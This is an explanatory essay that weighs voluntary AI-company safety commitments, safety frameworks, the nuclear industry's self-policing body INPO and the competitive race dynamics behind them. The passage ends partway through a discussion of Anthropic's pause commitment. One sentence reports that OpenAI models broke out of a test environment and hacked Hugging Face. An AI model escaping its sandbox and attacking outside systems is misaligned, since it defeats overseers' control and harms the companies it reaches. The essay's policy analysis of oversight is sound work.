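# Self-Regulation by AI Companies: Whether It Is Enough, and Whether It Gives Cover for Harmful Practices

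## What self-regulation means, and what it would have to achieve

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces rules for its own conduct when no law requires it to. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have adopted such rules since 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals test their own models for severe dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They also decide what test results would indicate too much danger, and whether their safeguards are good enough to go ahead. Most of these rules apply only to frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

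Critics argue that the rules AI companies set for themselves cannot last while the companies race one another and the technology changes every few months. They also argue that these rules shield harmful practices from law. Defenders reply that companies understand their own models better than legislators do and can correct bad rules faster.

### From a company's own policy to law

In the Australian Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation*, a government taskforce defined self-regulation as regulation by industry. The taskforce expected industries to regulate themselves when they had an incentive, such as raising sales by winning consumers' confidence or preventing state regulation. The state's influence varies widely across the arrangements the term covers.

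The state has the least influence over a policy that a single company sets for itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks under one such policy, the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company's chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and its board approves any change to the policy.

Companies can also set up a common body to write guidance for all of them. The main one in AI is the Frontier Model Forum. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counted six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's report on safeguards covers methods such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, training models to refuse requests and restricting who gets access. It acknowledges weaknesses,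 including that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse. But the report describes what members do and lets each choose the methods that suit it, so it is more shared guidance than a standard that a member could break.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that companies negotiate with the government. It carries no legal penalty of its own. Seven AI companies made such commitments to the White House in July 2023.

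Further along the scale, the state supervises rules that companies write. Coglianese and Mendelson, in *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, treat this "meta-regulation" as one alternative to command-and-control rules. In its best-known form, according to *What is meta-regulation?*, a business develops its own rules and submits them to a regulator for approval. California's Senate Bill 53 is a looser version. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and lists the topics to cover, but leaves much of the content to the developer. OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate document to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for AI.

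Under direct law, the state writes the rules and punishes those who break them. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, has used long-standing consumer protection law against companies such as DoNotPay for unsubstantiated claims about their AI products.

A scheme's place on this scale does not show whether anyone checks the company's conduct. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation programmes for American industries, distinguishes review from accountability in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). Review lets a government and a company learn about a model's risks together, but accountability usually requires more, including standards, independent evaluation and some way of comparing conduct with promises.

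### The commitments of 2023 to 2026

The first large AI promises to a government came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains their eight commitments. The companies agreed to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
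2. work towards sharing information on risks with one another and with governments, and set up or join a forum for common standards;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
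7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so they would not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. The Associated Press noted at the time, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the text named nobody to audit the companies or hold them to account. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

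Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues note that the September round also changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, which brought in companies that trailed the leaders.

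At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations from several countries, including Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China, went further. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each would define the thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and test whether it had. In the extreme, they committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This pause commitment is the most demanding promise that AI companies have made. But the text also gave the companies considerable discretion. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors". They could withhold commercially sensitive details, and they had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part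 in their assessments.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which the US government would review frontier models before release. Three months later the administration had still not published the framework, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged it to do so. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on September 29 on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but the accord creates no new legal requirements. The 2023 commitments were a bridge to regulation, whereas the signatories of the accord, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, say only that it "may make sense" to codify the steps over time.

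### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its frontier models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September.

Under this design, a company must have certain safeguards in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. The company starts with a threat model, an account of how its AI could lead to severe harm. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each, the company sets a threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an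 expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

Tests should then show whether a model crosses the threshold. They have to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or stronger protection of the weights, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

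The last part is governance, meaning who makes decisions, who hears about them and how the policy may change. Anthropic, for example, shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and, about once a year, commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. That review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

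| Element | Companies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Oversight of how the company carries out the policy | 12 |
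| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards and oversight. Fewer commit to measures that could stop a launch, or to the thorough testing that would show when to stop one.

### Two questions that need separate answers

Whether self-regulation is sufficient depends on how much risk remains after companies have taken their own measures. A safety measure gives cover when it shields a harmful practice from scrutiny or law without reducing the harm, whether or not anyone intended it to. A company's sincerity doesn't settle either question, though people often treat it as if it did.

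| | The harm falls | The harm remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere policy** | A company builds filters against weapons-related content because its own policy makes them a condition of release. | A company keeps every promise, while rivals release equally dangerous models without safeguards. |
| **Insincere policy** | A company publishes a policy for the good name, and a regulator or court later holds it to the text. | A company publishes a policy and changes nothing, and legislators conclude that they need not act. |

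Anthropic offers a real example of the top row. Anthropic (2026) reported that its policy had pushed it to develop increasingly accurate filters for chemical and biological content. It also wrote in that post that the strongest safeguards it had once planned might prove impossible without collective action. Both claims are the company's own account, but the second is hardly self-serving as a description of what one company can achieve.

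An insincere policy can do some good because other people can use it. BBB National Programs observes that regulators and courts often refer to voluntary standards when they judge whether a company behaved reasonably. Without that outside pressure, a company may land in the bottom right cell. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing.

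Sincere companies can also provide cover for harmful practices. If legislators look at one careful developer and conclude that the industry is managing the problem, careless developers benefit. A company could also screen its models rigorously for biological weapons risks and, because of its reputation for doing so, avoid questions about what its chatbot tells teenagers. Sincerity still helps predict what a company will do, since one that cares about the harm is more likely to maintain its safeguards when nobody is watching.

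### Five tests of sufficiency

Self-regulation is sufficient if it can keep risk at a publicly acceptable level without further legal compulsion. To do that, a scheme has to cover all relevant companies, set strict enough rules, get companies to follow them, last over time and keep up with new models. A scheme that meets only some of these conditions is insufficient, for example if half the industry ignores strict rules or if every company follows rules that demand little.

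Coverage means that the rules apply to every company able to cause the harm. So far, coverage is incomplete. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six organisations, including Mistral and Zhipu, that agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework by about the end of 2025. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the September 2026 White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

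Stringency is about how much risk the rules allow. Because a company chooses its own threshold, it can meet that threshold and still impose more risk than the public would accept. There is also no agreed figure to compare the threshold with. In the March 2025 edition of its survey, METR noted that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

Compliance means that companies do what they promised. Researchers who study organisations call a gap between formal policy and practice "decoupling". Outsiders struggle to measure compliance in AI. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments and found an average of 53%, but they counted only public evidence, so a low score can mean that a company disclosed little or that it broke its promises.

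Durability is whether a company keeps a rule once following it hurts its business. A promise to pause is easy to keep while every model is far below the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how, as models came closer, Anthropic turned some of its unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI has reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some training for two weeks after a security incident and signs that a coming model might reach its Critical threshold.

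Finally, rules and measurements have to keep up with the models. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

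The need for rules to keep up conflicts with the need for durability. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. A company that can revise its rules this often can quickly respond to new evidence or drop an inconvenient promise. The number of revisions does not show which happened, so one has to read what each revision changed and whether it made the policy stricter or looser.

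### Why the answer may depend on the harm

Self-regulation could pass these tests for one kind of harm and fail them for another. If a company exaggerates what its AI product can do, customers notice, complain and ask for refunds, and a regulator can fine the company afterwards. The harm is visible and money can repair most of it, so a voluntary rule can fail several times and improve after each failure. Some consumer harms are more serious, and money cannot make up for a death, but even then a visible pattern of cases can force a change.

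Much of the favourable evidence on self-regulation comes from consumer markets and is weaker than it looks. The OECD's *Industry Self Regulation* draws on 23 case studies in fields such as advertising, toys and telecommunications. Most of the schemes had no independent evaluation, and the report leaves out areas where self-regulation did not work. The case studies can illustrate how a good scheme operates, but they can't be used to estimate how often schemes fail.

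There is no such second chance after catastrophic harm. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". No company could pay for damage on that scale, and most of the victims would never have been its customers. A clean record doesn't prove much either, because bad rules with some luck would produce the same record as good ones. Self-regulation therefore has to pass the five tests in advance, on indirect evidence. Gaps in coverage also matter far more, since a single company outside the scheme could cause the harm.

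## The case that private standards can work better than state rules

Defenders of self-regulation compare private rules with the law that a legislature would actually write and an agency would enforce. They expect that law to be late or poorly suited to AI, so their case doesn't depend on AI companies being unusually virtuous.

Supporters of private standards differ over how much government they want behind the rules. When six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, President Trump said he saw "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also praised the accord, but partly because the courts and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that break it. The fullest academic version of the case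 is *Governing AI Without Agencies* by Gavoor (2026), a law professor at George Washington University. Gavoor argues that Congress is slow and divided and that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies, so industry bodies will do much of the near-term work of governing AI. The strongest bodies Gavoor describes would audit their members and punish those who break the rules, which goes well beyond the accord.

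The first four of the argument's five premises concern how good the rules would be, and only the fifth gives a reason to expect companies to follow them. Even if all five are true, they show only that private standards would do better than state rules, not that private standards would be enough.

### Premise 1: companies know their systems better than officials do

The developer of a frontier model knows what data went into it, how training changed its behaviour and which tests it failed. Much of this is secret, and some of it is unwritten knowledge held by a few engineers. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) accepts this but rejects purely voluntary rules. Thomas adds that governments would struggle even with full access to the information, because their pay and hiring rules make it hard to attract people who could interpret it.

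But companies that know a risk well can still misjudge it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks, which presumably knew their own positions best, assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Firms such as Bear Stearns misjudged their exposure to a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the agency's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up in 2010, used the episode as a warning against self-policing without a regulator.

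Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but their expertise doesn't tell them how much of that risk the public should bear. In an Associated Press report carried by KSL, former US Treasury official Graham Steele asked whether AI companies are "the right ones" to make decisions with such broad consequences.

Defenders of private standards can answer both points by dividing the work. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes leaving research, testing and technical standards to private experts and giving a federal agency the final word on blocking a model. This keeps the premise that private experts know the most, but gives up the idea that they should also decide.

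### Premise 2: companies can revise their rules faster than legislatures can revise statutes

Gavoor writes that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline", and City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* quotes the line in arguing for self-regulation. Thomas points out that rules fitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. A company can revise its own standards as soon as its board agrees.

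David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He told the Associated Press that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks", and that the accord is "no substitute for hard law". If models change that fast, a company will often have to choose between following its rule and meeting its launch date, and it will be tempted to loosen the rule.

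A defender might reply that the state can require companies to have rules without writing the technical content, as California already roughly does with safety frameworks. This is a good reply, but it narrows the premise to the claim that speed is a reason to keep test thresholds out of statutes. The need for speed doesn't justify letting companies go without thresholds or drop them without telling anyone.

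### Premise 3: private rules can cross borders

A company can apply one safety policy wherever it trains or sells a model, while a national regulator has much less power abroad. Nuclear power offers a precedent. In the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), public policy professor David Victor describes how the American industry's self-regulatory body became the model for a global one that helps review nearly every reactor in the world.

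AI has nothing comparable yet. All six companies that signed the September accord are American, and Chinese state media said that a "global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Governments can also cooperate across borders, as they have on nuclear materials through the International Atomic Energy Agency since 1957.

Victor suggests that a few big companies working inside the United States could form a consortium, because they control most of the frontier market, and then expand it abroad. This is plausible but has not yet been demonstrated in AI.

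### Premise 4: premature law can fix the wrong practice or protect incumbents

Laws can preserve methods that regulators adopted when they knew little about a technology. According to *Nuclear Power Regulation*, an article from the 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited its methods from a period when nobody could calculate a plant's overall safety, so early regulators wrote detailed requirements for the parts they could specify. The NRC still relied mainly on detailed requirements when the article appeared, although it could have set performance targets instead. AI regulators face a similar temptation, since they also lack an overall measure of safety and might require whichever tests happen to exist. Hemphill and Longstreet conclude in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* that governments should let industries define their own best practices.

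Waiting to regulate can also be dangerous. After political opposition blocked federal and state rules on toxic coal ash, American power companies managed the waste under a voluntary "Action Plan", and the US Environmental Protection Agency reduced its involvement. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash into nearby land and rivers. The National Commission cited this as another case of self-policing without enough government backing. Defenders of waiting can fairly reply that coal ash was not a new technology, and that their premise applies to fields where nobody yet knows what good practice looks like. Their argument should then weaken as AI companies learn which safeguards work.

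The worry that rules protect incumbents applies to private rules at least as strongly as to state rules. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a common standards body. Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Cato Institute makes a milder complaint about the accord, that the leading companies wrote rules that may eventually govern everyone without including smaller companies. Thomas thinks the danger is modest at the frontier, where computing power already costs billions of dollars and the cost of compliance would keep few rivals out. If Thomas is right, though, state rules would not protect incumbents much either, so the worry about incumbents favours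 neither side.

### Premise 5: outside pressures give companies reasons to comply

Customers can leave a company with unreliable products, insurers can charge it more, courts can punish broken promises and employees can quit in protest. Defenders of self-regulation expect these pressures to hold companies to their standards, as an inspector would. Cato, for instance, argues that because companies made the accord's promises in public, the FTC could act against any company that broke them.

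These pressures vary a lot in how well they work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that consumers can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well, since testers publish error rates and reviewers document faults. Businesses find it harder to foresee what will happen when they build a complex model into their operations. Insurance could help them, because an insurer that has examined a product can vouch for it. Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups now sell such cover, but only for small and medium accidents. Trout, who works for one of those start-ups, thinks insurance against catastrophes would need a legal mandate.

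Employees have had some influence on AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, though the timing doesn't prove that his resignation prompted them to. A few weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company said the researchers had violated its policies on sensitive information, while the researchers said that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". Whichever account is right, employees are a weak check on their companies if they fear for their jobs.

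Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser and now co-director of the non-profit AI Now, told the Associated Press that self-regulation had "failed to work" and had not even ensured that companies obeyed existing law. Courts and customers have even less power over a company when the harm is catastrophic, and insurers struggle too. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

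The remaining incentive is reputation. If one company's disaster would ruin the entire industry, every company has a selfish reason to police the others. The best evidence for the defenders' case is a real example of this.

### How the nuclear industry came to police itself

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46%, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and told the industry it must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that promotes safety and, by its own rules, does not lobby.

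The standard account is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Rees draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe appalling safety practices before the accident and a transformation afterwards, with INPO as a powerful force behind it. The title means that each company was hostage to the least careful one, because the public and the regulators would blame every plant for an accident at any of them.

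INPO turned that shared fear into a routine of inspections, which the National Commission described as it stood in 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were its own full-time inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest joined for that one inspection and had to come from other companies' plants. The team spent two weeks on the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on its report. It watched how crews handled emergencies in a simulator and how managers responded to known faults. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they would encourage people to tick boxes.

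Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant scored 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. A 5 triggered a shutdown, although no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO congratulated the plants that scored 1 at a larger dinner. The public never saw the grades. Secrecy probably made inspectors and managers more candid, but it also prevented outsiders from checking whether INPO graded honestly.

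Insurance reinforced the peer pressure. The plants' owners insured their own losses through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they owned together. It looked at the grades and charged safer sites less. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no company had ever tried the second option. Devanney, who considers INPO's experienced plant operators much better inspectors than the NRC's, also says that membership was voluntary in theory, but a plant outside INPO would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance.

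The NRC backed up INPO's work with its own inspections and the power to close a plant. INPO met with the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular sites. The two worked together in this way at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sterner letters. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting the plant, a panel INPO had convened condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

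INPO took at least three years to get results at Peach Bottom, the case usually cited as proof of its power, and its letters and peer pressure did not work until the regulator had closed the plant.

### How much of the improvement INPO can claim

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that James Ellis, then INPO's president, gave the oil spill commission.

| Typical US reactor | 1980s | 2010 |
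|---|---|---|
| Output, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns a year | About 7 | 0 |
| Routine radiation exposure of workers | Baseline | One sixth of the baseline |

These are large gains, but they are hard to credit to INPO in particular. Every American operator joined, so there is no group of similar plants outside INPO to compare them with. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* also describes more government regulation and tougher enforcement after the accident, and traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements of the period. Owners had a commercial reason to raise output as well, since they earn more when a reactor runs more of the time. Finally, all three figures measure routine operation, and a plant can run smoothly for years while the chance of a disaster grows.

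Something like that happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In March 2002 the plant's staff found that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. By then INPO had been inspecting plants for about two decades, and one of its main jobs is to spread operating experience between them. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* presents the findings of a task force that judged the damage preventable and blamed the owner, the NRC and the wider nuclear industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience.

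The federal regulator, the NRC, did no better. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, the NRC named Davis-Besse among the country's top-performing plants on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how far corrosion had eroded the plant's safety margins. Davis-Besse is therefore poor evidence for relying on either INPO or the NRC alone. The Union has also criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little scepticism and for depending on the industry's money.

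The better evidence for INPO comes from particular cases, such as Peach Bottom. Ellis also said that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to close plants, or delay opening them, until they fixed specific problems. The National Commission concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped". That seems right, though nobody can say how much it helped.

INPO has always worked alongside a regulator, so even a generous estimate of its effect would not show that private standards work better than state rules. Defenders of private standards can fairly reply that state rules were not enough on their own either. As Thomas points out, government regulation and insurance both existed before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and failed to prevent it. The nuclear record supports adding a strong private body to a strong public one. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power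 Industry* (2015), Ellis himself described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

### The conditions for success, and whether frontier AI meets them

In the subtitle of a talk, Ellis asks why INPO works and "why can't it be replicated". The most important condition for its success is that an accident at one plant would harm every operator. This gives companies a reason to care how their rivals behave, but it doesn't make any of them careful, because a company that skips a precaution keeps all the savings and bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation. Trout expects this free-rider problem to lead AI developers to take too little care.

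American reactor owners were in that position before 1979. In 1975 Congress made them share the costs of any major accident, but they built no effective body to police one another until after the accident at Three Mile Island. A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. The industry's common fear led to safer plants only when INPO added inspections, grades and penalties.

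Trout and Akhil Bhardwaj, the professor of strategy who wrote the *Live Science* article, think AI companies are hostages of each other in this way. There is some support for this view. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident and others brought the whole industry's leaders to the White House, including those whose models had done nothing similar. But the leaders left with only a voluntary accord, and their companies remained free to operate. Victor, who sits on an INPO advisory board, doubts that any incident so far is serious enough to inspire real self-regulation. An AI accident could also send customers to a competitor with a better safety record, which would reward that competitor for staying out of any common scheme.

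Effective self-regulation needs more than companies that share a common fate. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* puts a direct penalty for breaking the rules first among the conditions for an effective programme. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, argue that self-regulation can work in some contexts, and they stress external pressure and the role of the state. Trout cites their article to support the claim that INPO's regime needs a constant threat of tougher regulation to survive.

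The body must also be separate from the industry's lobbyists. The National Commission wanted offshore drilling to have a body like INPO, but not under the American Petroleum Institute, which both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied against regulation. Federal regulators had adopted many of those standards as law, and an industry representative said the standards had fallen to the "lowest common denominator".

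The table sets these conditions, together with the differences between industries that Ellis and the National Commission identified, against frontier AI in late 2026.

| Condition | US nuclear power | Frontier AI | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident harms all | Three Mile Island turned much of the public against nuclear power | Incidents draw attention to the whole industry but have not yet threatened its business | Partly |
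| All operators belong | All 26 companies joined, and their insurer expected it | Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese developer are outside the 2026 accord | No |
| Members can inspect each other | Regional companies competed little and had few secrets | Developers compete directly and guard their methods | No |
| Inspectors know what good practice is | Plants used a few well-known designs | Models change quickly and safety tests can give ambiguous results | Partly |
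| Inspectors are expert and independent | INPO paid industry salaries and did not lobby | The money and the engineers exist, but no such inspectorate does | Not yet |
| Poor performance is costly | Chief executives saw each other's grades, and premiums rose | Bad publicity costs something, but insurers cover only smaller accidents | Mostly not |
| A regulator can stop operations | The NRC could close a plant or revoke its licence | The US government has restricted some Anthropic models through export controls, under no settled rules | Partly |

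The last row needs explaining because Victor argues that the US government can no longer intervene credibly. The export controls show that it can act when it wants to, but Cato complains that nobody knows when it will. The accord doesn't specify what would count as a breach or what the penalty would be, and a threat that a company can't predict gives it little reason to behave well in advance.

Government could supply several of the missing conditions. A law could make membership compulsory and let rivals cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust rules. Gavoor considers those rules the central constraint on private governance. But a law could not give AI companies separate territories or remove their reasons for secrecy. Inspectors on loan from a rival lab would see what the host lab most wants to hide. Victor suggests hiring engineers directly instead and paying them enough to stay.

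The conditions that make private standards work do not last by themselves. Only one of nine nuclear companies started during the data-centre boom has joined INPO, according to Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*. Every earlier operator had joined. The NRC has delegated part of its oversight of training to INPO, so a start-up that doesn't join may avoid checks that the government used to make.

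## The argument from competition and speed

Unlike regional nuclear operators, AI developers compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. The main argument that self-regulation is insufficient starts from this rivalry, and it works even if everyone in the industry is honest and worried about safety. It has five premises:

1. Safety costs time and money.
2. A company that skips it can take business from one that doesn't.
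3. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people outside the company.
4. No company can make its rivals follow a rule.
5. AI advances so quickly that there is little time to notice a mistake and correct it.

According to Thomas, a company that invests more in safety releases its models later and loses customers, and may then lose the investors who would have paid for the computing power for its next model. Thomas adds that OpenAI responded to this pressure by cutting the time it spent testing models before release.

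### A two-company example

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between developing a model carefully and racing. The numbers measure how well each company does, with A's result first.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing is therefore A's better choice whatever B does (a "dominant" strategy), and the same is true for B. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Promises don't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

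Racing always has a payoff exactly 1 higher than care, so an expected penalty above 1 makes care the better choice in every case. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so weak inspection requires very large penalties. If an inspector catches only a quarter of the companies that race, the penalty has to be above 4, which is more than a lone racer's entire payoff.

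Two of the numbers could be different, because customers may trust the whole industry more when both companies are careful, and a company that races alone may frighten some of them away.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A now does better by being careful too, getting 4 instead of 3. If B races, A still does better by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Nobody needs to punish anyone, because each company will be careful once it is confident enough that the other will be.

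If *q* is the probability that B is careful, care earns A an average of 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, while racing earns it 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Care is the better choice when *q* is above one half, which doesn't seem hard to reach with one rival. But suppose A has seven rivals, each 90% likely to be careful independently of the others, and a single racer is enough to ruin the outcome for everyone. The chance that all seven are careful is only about 48%, so A should race.

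Neither table includes the harm to outsiders. Two companies that trust each other completely might settle on a level of care that suits them both but is far too low for the public. Mutual assurance can solve the rivalry problem, but the third premise would still be true.

### Which game AI companies are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the first game, the prisoner's dilemma, in its headline. Companies tend to describe the second. For example, a Lawfare article quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

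A company in an assurance game would say that, but so could a company in a prisoner's dilemma, because it wouldn't have to act on the statement until its rivals had verifiably stopped. The way to tell them apart is to see whether a company stays careful once it can see that its rivals are careful, and no frontier developer has been in that position yet.

The answer probably also depends on the safeguard. Anthropic reports that it put its current protections against chemical and biological misuse in place alone and at reasonable cost, and that some competitors then built similar filters. Companies may adopt cheap measures like these whatever their rivals do. At the other extreme, the research organisation RAND considers security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Long delays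 and expensive security fall between the two. A company can take these measures, but it may lose its position if its rivals don't do the same, and a serious pause commitment would require both.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best-documented attempt by a single company to restrain itself. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Employees presented this as a firm promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment.

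Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the beginning, and GovAI traces how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic extended it to ordinary competition, so that it applied whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, though it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

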